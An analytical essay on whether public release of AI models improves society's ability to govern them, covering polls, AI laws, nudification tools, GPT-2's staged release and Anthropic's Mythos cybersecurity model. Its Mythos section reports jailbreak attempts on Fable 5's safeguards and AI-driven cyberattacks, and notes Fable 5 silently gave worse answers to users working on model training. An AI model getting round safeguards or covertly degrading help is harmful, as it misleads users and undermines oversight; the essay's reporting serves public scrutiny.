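Most Americans also want more regulation, though nobody can say whether ChatGPT increased that demand, because pollsters started repeating their questions too late. The share who say the government isn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, so demand for regulation can evidently grow while use is also growing.

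A survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful for comparing users with non-users because it interviewed 1,241 people twice. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, a change small enough to be chance. In the second wave, 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month gave this answer, compared with 63% of heavy users. Haslberger and colleagues' experiment would suggest a difference in this direction, but a clear majority of heavy users still wanted the government to do more.

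Support for AI rules varies with what pollsters ask people to give up. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80% would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. When a 2025 survey of all 50 American states asked about federal regulation, only 41% expected it not to go far enough, while 27% feared it would go too far. Comparing Gallup's 80% with Zhang and Dafoe's 82% from seven years earlier reveals little about whether opinion changed, because Gallup asked people to accept slower progress and the earlier question named no tradeoff.

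Public demand for AI regulation extends beyond the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was strong in all seven countries. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, and a proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation, and so were people who knew more about AI. The second finding counts against the idea that the public wants rules only because it is ignorant.

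Some of these opinions are about governments more than about AI. Pew found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and the 20-point rise among Democrats is easier to explain by that change than by their experience with chatbots.

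### Attention and understanding

Early release could increase attention to AI, meaning how much the public and politicians think about it, without improving their understanding of what it can do, how it fails and what a rule would change. Premise 2 depends on that understanding.

Most surveys measure understanding of AI by asking people how much they think they know, and the answers have changed much less than use has. In the countries Ipsos surveys, the share of people who say they have a good understanding of AI rose from 64% in 2022 to 68% in 2025. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who feel they know a good amount or a great deal went from 47% to 45% during a year when use grew quickly. A person could learn a lot about AI and still give the same answer,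 perhaps because learning made them more aware of what they don't know.

Self-ratings are also a poor guide to what people can do. In March 2026, 56% of Quinnipiac's respondents were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI fake, while 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. Respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than those who said they knew hardly anything to be very concerned about it (50% to 31%) and to be very excited about it (12% to 3%). People who follow a subject closely tend to have strong feelings about it, so these self-ratings may measure attention as much as knowledge.

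Forecasts are a better test because someone can eventually check them. Stanford HAI describes a project by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts and members of the public predicted AI's progress. On questions about what AI would be able to do, public views matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts can be wrong too, but 51% of Quinnipiac's respondents said AI had developed faster than they expected, and only 8% said slower. After more than three years of access to chatbots, people still had not learned how quickly the technology was changing, which is among the most important things to know when writing rules for future systems.

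Few surveys include factual questions about AI, as the Meta forum's did. A German government survey of 1,506 people in June 2023 included a question on whether they had heard of the EU's planned AI regulation, which is closer to a test of attention than of knowledge. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers and found that people who were interested in AI and sought information about it were more likely to know of the regulation. Support for legal requirements depended more on political leanings and on whether people thought the EU's plans were adequate.

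Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published since 2011, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. They found almost no empirical work on attitudes to artificial general intelligence. Researchers have therefore learned a good deal since ChatGPT about what people think of chatbots, hiring software and medical AI, but very little about what they think of the systems OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build.

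Public attention can also shift quickly for reasons unrelated to using AI. The largest change between the two Annenberg surveys was in opposition to building data centres locally, which rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Heavy AI users and non-users were almost equally opposed, at 60% and 64%. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, 72% mentioned electricity costs, which people can learn about from a utility bill or a town meeting without using a chatbot.

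### From ChatGPT's launch to the first laws

ChatGPT got politicians' attention. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the launch, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In October President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. A few days later the British government hosted ministers and AI companies at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

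Legislation took longer. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT brought chatbots into mass use, and member states were discussing how to cover general-purpose systems before the launch. The launch led negotiators to write much more detailed duties for the companies that make these systems. They agreed on the law in December 2023, and those duties began to apply in August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

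In the United States, public attention has led to less regulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI. But in 2025, when states were considering hundreds of bills, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state regulation, according to Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*. The public was paying attention to AI by then, though only 37% of Americans in that year's 50-state survey had used ChatGPT.

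It is harder to say how much of this required public release. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers covered both heavily. The warnings would probably have received less notice if readers had never heard of ChatGPT, but experts can issue such warnings after testing a model privately. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by an imitation of his voice. He could have given the same demonstration with a model that had not been released to the public.

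Harm to individuals has also prompted laws. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and campaigned for regulation, telling California legislators what had happened to her son. In October 2025 California adopted a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where public views on regulation have responded strongly to prominent events.

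Governments can also act before the public has learned anything. The US government, for example, ordered Anthropic within days of Fable 5's launch to restrict the model.

### From nudification tools to the EU ban

Nudification tools use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Their release spread this harmful ability for years before the EU banned the tools, and most of the victims had never used one.

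An anonymous programmer released an early example, DeepNude, in June 2019. He withdrew it within days, after a journalist wrote about it, but copies continued to circulate. By July 2020 users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes it made of more than 100,000 women, according to the security company Sensity. In September 2023 more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, some as young as 11, discovered that boys had made and passed around fake nudes of them.

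European lawmakers first targeted the people who shared the fake nude pictures. A 2024 directive on violence against women gave member states until June 2027 to make sharing them a crime. The AI Act, which the EU adopted the same year, required labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). Labels do little to help a schoolgirl whose classmates already know the picture is fake, and the act did not ban nudification tools.

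Meanwhile the technology became easier to use. In 2025 Ata Uslu, a researcher on the 50-state survey, warned that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now let anyone turn a photo into a video "on their phone, in under a minute, for free". Around New Year 2026, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

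The European Commission opened an investigation that January. Its plan to amend the AI Act, published two months earlier, did not include a ban on nudification tools, but the European Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok scandal and nearly seven and a half years after DeepNude.

The Grok scandal does seem to have caused the ban, and a quiet release to a few testers would not have had the same political effect. Supporters of early release could point to those eleven months as proof that society learns from use and then acts. But lawmakers learned little in 2026 that they could not have learned from DeepNude's few days on sale, or from the girls in Almendralejo. They already knew what the tools did and whom they hurt. They lacked pressure to act, which came from news coverage of harm too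 widespread to ignore. The users' requests added nothing to anyone's understanding of the problem, and they harmed the women and girls in the photographs.

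## Information hazards and limited access

People who used Grok to make fake nudes harmed one victim at a time, with pictures that anyone could recognise as abuse. A model that can break into computers could let one user do damage across a whole country, and the people affected might never learn that AI was involved. Premise 6, that the harm done by release in the meantime is tolerable, is much harder to defend for such a model than for a chatbot that edits emails.

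### What a release spreads

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help. Drawing attention to published facts can also make them more dangerous, because an attacker has many methods to choose from and saves time by learning which ones experts fear most.

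A released AI model can spread dangerous knowledge through its answers, such as instructions a novice would need months to piece together. The developer can stop the model from giving the same answer again, but people who have read it still know it.

A model also gives people capabilities they would not otherwise have, such as searching a large program for security flaws. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can take these capabilities away, as Anthropic did within days of launching Fable 5. That works only if the developer knows who has access. Solaiman points out that approved users can share their passwords or screens with people the developer never approved.

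Publishing a model's weights permanently gives others access to its capabilities. Anyone who removes the safeguards also gets the knowledge those safeguards kept out of the model's answers.

News that something is possible is just as hard to take back, and it spreads even when hardly anyone can use the model. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb, where merely showing that it worked made others more likely to succeed in building one. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it told rival developers and criminal gangs that a language model could find serious software flaws by itself. Silence would also have been risky, because the owners of the software needed to know. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable.

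### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). So at first it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It published the 355 million parameter version in May, the 774 million version in August, and the full 1.5 billion version in November.

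In the meantime OpenAI let a few outside research groups study the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version published in May. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

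Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. After newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, some accused OpenAI of courting publicity. Others complained that academics could not check claims about a model they did not have. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica that anyone could download. They estimated that it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train.

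The lack of misuse does not settle who was right, since it could mean either that GPT-2 was harmless or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The critics have the better case about GPT-2 itself, because the replica did no obvious harm either. But people started using language models for spam and propaganda once the models were good enough, so OpenAI had identified real dangers, though it expected them too soon.

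The episode changed how companies released language models. Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, looked at models announced between 2018 and 2022 and found that developers closed or limited access more often after GPT-2. Small models tended to stay open, while the most powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. She notes that caution could explain this, but companies also have commercial reasons to restrict access to their best models.

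### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In 2019 OpenAI was worried about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas in April 2026 Anthropic could point to what Mythos Preview had already done. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

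Project Glasswing was Anthropic's scheme for letting defenders use the model first. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

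| Date in 2026 | What happened | Outsiders who could use the full cybersecurity abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic starts using Mythos Preview internally | None |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits 150 more organisations, in 15 countries | About 200 organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and partners can upgrade to Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |
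| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend both new models | None, for the new models |
| 26 June | The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some users | A set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | The same US organisations, with talks about others |
| 6 October | Anthropic sets up three tiers of access | Security teams that qualify |
| 9 November | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations |

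That summer, the US government asked another company, OpenAI, to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, DW reported.

Limited release gave Anthropic a good deal of power over other companies. A firm with access could find security flaws in its products before attackers did, while a competitor without access had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic declined to name the 150 groups it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen those whose software matters most.

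Outsiders also found it hard to tell when the danger had passed. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from giving a handful of organisations access to selling a public version.

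Anthropic published evidence for its change of mind. It said that outsiders offered rewards for breaking the safeguards had spent over 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Then researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and their report led to the government's order of 12 June. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and retrained a classifier to block the technique in over 99% of cases. The new version also interrupts more harmless programming work.

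### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine when publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it than to help others prevent misuse. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to apply it. It helps defenders more if it brings extra people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

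In computer security these conditions often favour openness. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, who writes a patch that millions of computers install. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that their field works the same way. AI can be misused in ways that a patch can't fix, such as cloning a voice to deceive people.

Project Glasswing suggests that patching may be too slow even for software. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview found 6,202 flaws there that it rated as serious. Human reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious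 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Part of this backlog was temporary, because many reports were recent and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Organisations that employ their own programmers did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

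Defenders with staff and money can gain a lot from early access, while a volunteer who maintains widely used code may just get a longer list of problems. Anthropic seems to have recognised this. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits to help open-source maintainers, with patching among the priorities.

The head start also lasts only until somebody else builds a similar model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that models with downloadable weights are catching up. An independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a downloadable Chinese model, found that on structured cybersecurity tasks it was competitive with American models released a month or two earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. If downloadable models catch up with Mythos at a similar pace, Anthropic has given defenders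 some months, and the benefit depends on how many flaws they fix in that time.

On 24 November the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency explained that attackers were running security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models" or with access bought from illegal resellers, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and the NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

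This evidence matters for Premise 6 because the NCSC blamed open models and resellers, not Mythos or Fable. Developers of open models cannot tighten the safeguards or cut off a criminal, and resellers get round the controls on hosted models. Limiting the release of one company's best model would not have stopped these attacks, though it may have stopped worse ones. An earlier NCSC assessment also found that capable open-source models make it easier to build tools for defence as well as attack, so the recent attacks are not a measure of the net harm from publishing weights.

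Even so, defenders may be losing for now. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. A joint report by three security organisations, which CyberScoop cited in June, also concluded that attackers were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near future by exploiting flaws faster than anyone could patch them. If they are right, a small hospital that cannot update its systems within days may be unable to tolerate harm that a well-run bank can, and supporters of early release seldom say which organisations they mean when they call harm tolerable.

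### The facts that are least safe to show

Suppose a citizens' panel has to decide whether the public should get a model with all of Mythos's cybersecurity abilities. The panel would want to know whether the model could break into a hospital's computer systems. The most convincing proof would be an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals use and a program that exploits it. Publishing that would endanger patients, so the panel would have to decide without it.

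In cybersecurity the problem eases with time. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days after finding it, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic follows this rule and admits that the flaws it can describe in public lag behind what its models can do. This delay matters more because models are improving quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in February that AI's cybersecurity abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that pace. At the February rate, those abilities would grow by more than half in 90 days, so the public would be debating a weaker model than the one already in use.

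In biology, waiting may not help at all, because a dangerous fact about a virus remains dangerous even after the AI is updated. As a safer substitute for a dangerous task, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy, and found that Mythos-class models outperformed specialised ones. The public can read about that result without learning how to make anything harmful, but people have to take experts' word that skill at this task indicates skill at a dangerous one.

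Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is exaggerating a danger to advertise its product or playing it down to get permission to sell. Critics who suspected OpenAI of exaggerating about GPT-2 could test their suspicions after nine months because the company published the full model. Nobody will be able to do that with a model whose weights stay secret and whose most impressive results are confidential.

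### Informing people without giving them the model

Defenders of limited release reply that people can learn what they need to know without having the model. Solaiman's work supports part of this. Her scale runs from closed to open, with staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface and downloads in between. She also separates the model from the material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, such as test results and documentation of the training data, and from the material that would let someone rebuild it. A developer can therefore publish a good deal about a model's risks while keeping its weights secret.

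Structured access, a term Shevlane introduced, means letting outsiders use a model through an interface that limits and records what they do. Fable 5 is a very large-scale example. Its users can judge how well it does everyday work, but its classifiers hide its dangerous abilities and some harmless ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" at first sent a user to a weaker model.

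Undisclosed limits on a model can also mislead people about what it can do. When Fable 5 launched, it gave worse answers to people who wanted help with training advanced language models, without telling them. Anyone who tested it on that subject would have underestimated it and had no way of knowing. After a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell these users that a weaker model was answering them.

Published risk reports can tell citizens what ordinary users cannot see, including which dangers a company looked for, how it tested for them and what went wrong. Citizens still have to trust that the company ran the right tests and reported the embarrassing results. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never published one for a model it was not selling. The law may not require a report for a model that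 stays inside the company. California's SB 53 requires one before public release, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay arguing that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this reliance on trust. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, thought there was "something fishy" about the figures, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had not updated its public ledger of flaws for about three months.

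Anthropic has a partial answer to Schneier. For many of the flaws it cannot yet describe publicly, it has published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents, but changing a single word would change the hash. When Anthropic publishes the description after a patch, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company wrote the description months earlier. Until then, people have to trust that the flaw is real and serious.

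Independent tests require less trust in the developer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own claims, and it contradicts the suggestion that the model was all publicity. It does not settle Schneier's narrower point about finding flaws in real software.

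AISI also said that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation, because the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. Later tests have been harder. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC reported on 1 December that two models had solved AISI's toughest simulation, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

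A public body could turn tests like these into supervised demonstrations by inviting a citizens' panel to watch a model attack a simulated hospital on a closed network. AISI staff could explain each step, and a critic such as Schneier could question them. The hospital's software would contain only flaws that its makers had already patched, so a recording would give attackers little new. The demonstration would show the panel how fast the model works and how little help it needs more clearly than a 244-page report does.

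Its members would still need others to tell them how closely the imaginary hospital resembles a real one, and whether the organisers chose a typical attempt or the most dramatic one. They could rely less on the organisers' choice by asking to see all ten attempts, including the seven that failed. The organisers could also invite people who run hospital networks, who can judge the resemblance, and one of the volunteers who maintain the software.

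## Normalization: when use changes the standard of judgment

People who use a chatbot every day for years may come to accept things they would once have refused. A citizens' panel that spends an afternoon watching a model attack a simulated hospital has no time to get used to it. Premise 4 is that use informs people's judgment and does not merely accustom them to the product. If it is false, public release could make AI widely accepted without making anyone better able to govern it.

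Normalization is a shift in what people find acceptable that comes from habit rather than new reasons or evidence. Suppose an office starts recording its employees' keystrokes. The employees complain for a month, but two years later hardly any of them mind. This is normalization if they have just stopped thinking about the recording, but not if they have learned that managers use it only to trace software faults. A survey that asked only whether they objected would get the same answer in both cases.

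### Normalization and its neighbours

Familiarity can also change what people like. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people invented words and characters that looked Chinese, some of them up to 25 times. People guessed that the ones they had seen most often meant something good. Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect. Normalization concerns what people think is permissible rather than what they like. Someone can grow fond of a chatbot's voice and still think that children should not have chatbots.

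People can also stop wanting something because they cannot have it. The philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A man who gives up on finding a human therapist and then decides he never wanted one has adapted this way. Because his preference comes from a lack of alternatives, he might change his mind if a therapist became available.

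*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. It cites a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers were getting. Among those other customers, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the reliable one. The bias can arise without years of habit, since in another experiment an investment became much more popular when researchers merely described it as one the person already held.

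Experts can lower their standards too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Space shuttle engineers discovered that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. The shuttles kept coming back safely, so the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed after a cold night, and seven astronauts died. An AI company could make the same mistake if its model often misbehaves in tests without doing harm.

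People sometimes change their standards for good reasons, through moral learning. The share of Americans who told pollsters they approved of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Familiarity probably helped, because people who knew such couples could see that the objections were baseless. So acceptance that grows with familiarity need not come from habit.

### Why later approval may prove little

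Suppose a company releases a chatbot that acts as a lonely teenager's best friend. Most people would have rejected the idea if they had thought it over beforehand. Ten years later most of them accept it, and the company says this shows it was right to release the chatbot. But the release helped produce that acceptance, and might have done so whether or not the chatbot was good for teenagers.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Say the chances that the product is good or bad are even, and that people approve of a good product 90% of the time. If they judge it on its merits, they might approve of a bad one only 20% of the time. Their approval then raises the probability that the product is good from 50% to 82%:

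0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

If habit leads them to approve of a bad product 80% of the time, the same approval raises the probability only to 53%:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

The numbers are invented, but the point holds for other numbers too. The more likely people are to get used to a bad product, the less anyone can learn from their approval of it.

This argument works only if habit affects people's moral judgments as well as their preferences, and there is some evidence that it does. In *The moral repetition effect* (2022), the psychologist Daniel Effron found that people judged a misdeed less harshly if they had already read the same description of it, even though they had learned nothing new about the deed.

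The argument does not show that the original refusal was right. Most people who thought in 2022 that nobody should confide in a machine had never tried it, and they may have been biased towards what was familiar.

### The reply that early fear is a panic

Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, argue that early fear of a new technology is mistaken. They describe a cycle with four stages. At first, few people know about the technology and hardly anyone worries. Then campaigners, threatened industries and journalists spread alarm, and politicians take it up. Fear fades once the public uses the technology and sees its benefits, and finally the critics move on to something newer. Newspapers blamed murders and suicides on cheap novels in the nineteenth century and on jazz in the 1920s. Grady and Castro conclude that governments should wait until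 the panic has passed before making rules aimed at generative AI.

These examples are a good reason not to treat the public's first reaction as its wisest. But fear would also fade if people merely got used to a harmful technology, so its fading cannot show that it was baseless. Grady and Castro also chose their cases (books, recorded sound and film) from technologies most people are now glad to have.

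Even in those cases, critics sometimes won changes that made the technology fairer. The composer John Philip Sousa complained in 1908 that companies were copying his music onto their machines, a complaint Grady and Castro concede was legitimate. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records, and it gradually lifted the ban in return for royalties. People came to accept recorded music partly because its makers had started paying musicians, so putting off all rules until the alarm passes could make it less likely to pass.

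Attitudes to AI have not followed the cycle neatly either. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys in Switzerland, each of about 1,500 people, on seven kinds of decision that AI might make or assist with. Between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share preferring that humans decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. Grady and Castro could reply that 2023 was the height of the panic, when Swiss newspapers were writing far more about AI than before.

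That reply works less well for students at Ulster University in Northern Ireland. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed them each February from 2024 to 2026. Students reported growing experience with AI tools, but between 2025 and 2026 they became less likely to agree that AI has value in education or that people use it there "for good and helpful reasons". Almost none of them trusted AI to mark their work in any year. The worry among Americans under 30 also grew over roughly this period. The Ulster students had come to use AI routinely without thinking better of it, which is evidence against both automatic normalization and the panic cycle.

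The Chinese painters who were alarmed when image generators arrived fit the cycle better. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* reports that between 2022 and 2024 they came to view the software more favourably and worried less about competition and falling demand. It attributes this "gradual normalization" to growing familiarity and confidence. The painters' ratings alone don't show whether they were right to worry less because demand for their paintings had held up, or had resigned themselves to a fall in demand.

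### How to tell learning from habit

Researchers could start by checking whether people's knowledge has grown along with their approval. They would need factual questions whose answers matter for the rules, such as what a companion chatbot's maker does with private conversations. Someone who approves of the product more than they did a year earlier, but answers no more of these questions correctly than before, has probably just got used to it.

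Researchers could also test how people respond to evidence of harm by showing users and non-users the same credible study in which a product harmed some of its users. People who accept the product for good reasons should reconsider at least a little. Experienced users might reasonably change their minds less than others because they already know more, so the study would have to contain something new to everyone. If users still hardly changed their minds after reading such a study, habit would be a likely explanation.

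It is harder to find out whether people would choose the technology if they did not already have it. Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test for a similar problem. Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe method. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to lower it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one. This is unlikely, since only a few of the possible levels can be better than those just above and below them. People who cannot explain why the present level would be one of those few probably have a status quo bias.

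The test can be applied to the number of hours a week that people spend with companion chatbots. Someone who thinks reducing those hours would be bad should be asked whether increasing them would be good. If they oppose both changes, they have to explain why companies and customers have arrived at the right amount. The test is harder to use on people who opposed these chatbots before anyone had one, because nobody can spend less than zero hours with them. But they could be asked whether lonely people would also be better off without radio or pets.

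People may reject a change in either direction for reasons other than status quo bias. The change itself can do harm. Taking a chatbot away from someone who relies on it could hurt her even if she would have been better off never having had it. Bostrom and Ord extend the test to account for this. They imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent treatment that makes up for the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start. Nobody would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this, so the higher level of intelligence must be better. A rough equivalent for chatbots is to take them away until people have found other company, and then see whether they want the chatbots back.

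Finally, researchers could compare users with non-users who have the same information. If both groups reach similar views, the information probably explains those views. If only the users approve, they may have grown used to the technology, or they may have learned something from using it that they couldn't have learned from a briefing. These explanations are hardest to tell apart on questions about intimacy and companionship, where Paul's argument about experience is strongest.

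### Companion chatbots

Few studies measure habituation to AI directly. Many measure whether people like a chatbot or intend to use it again, but hardly any compare what the same people consider acceptable before and after a period of use.

In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Afterwards, they found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and to tell them intimate things. The increase was smallest for advice, at 0.17 points on the rating scale, and largest for intimate disclosure, at 0.74. In two of the three versions of the chatbot, people also became less comfortable asking other humans for advice.

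This looks like normalization, but people also rated the chatbot as more competent and useful each day, and those ratings may have been accurate. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice or from spending a week thinking about relationships.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that repeated use can change beliefs without teaching people anything. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of one language model to make five versions, ranging in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. By the end, people who had talked to the warmer versions believed more strongly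 that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, by about 5 points out of 100. In a separate trial, a single conversation made no detectable difference a month later.

Both groups had used the same underlying model, and the researchers had changed only how warm it was. A model's warmth is not evidence of whether AI systems in general are conscious, so at least some of the gap between the groups must have come from something other than learning. Most participants still doubted that AI is conscious, but beliefs of this kind could affect what laws people want.

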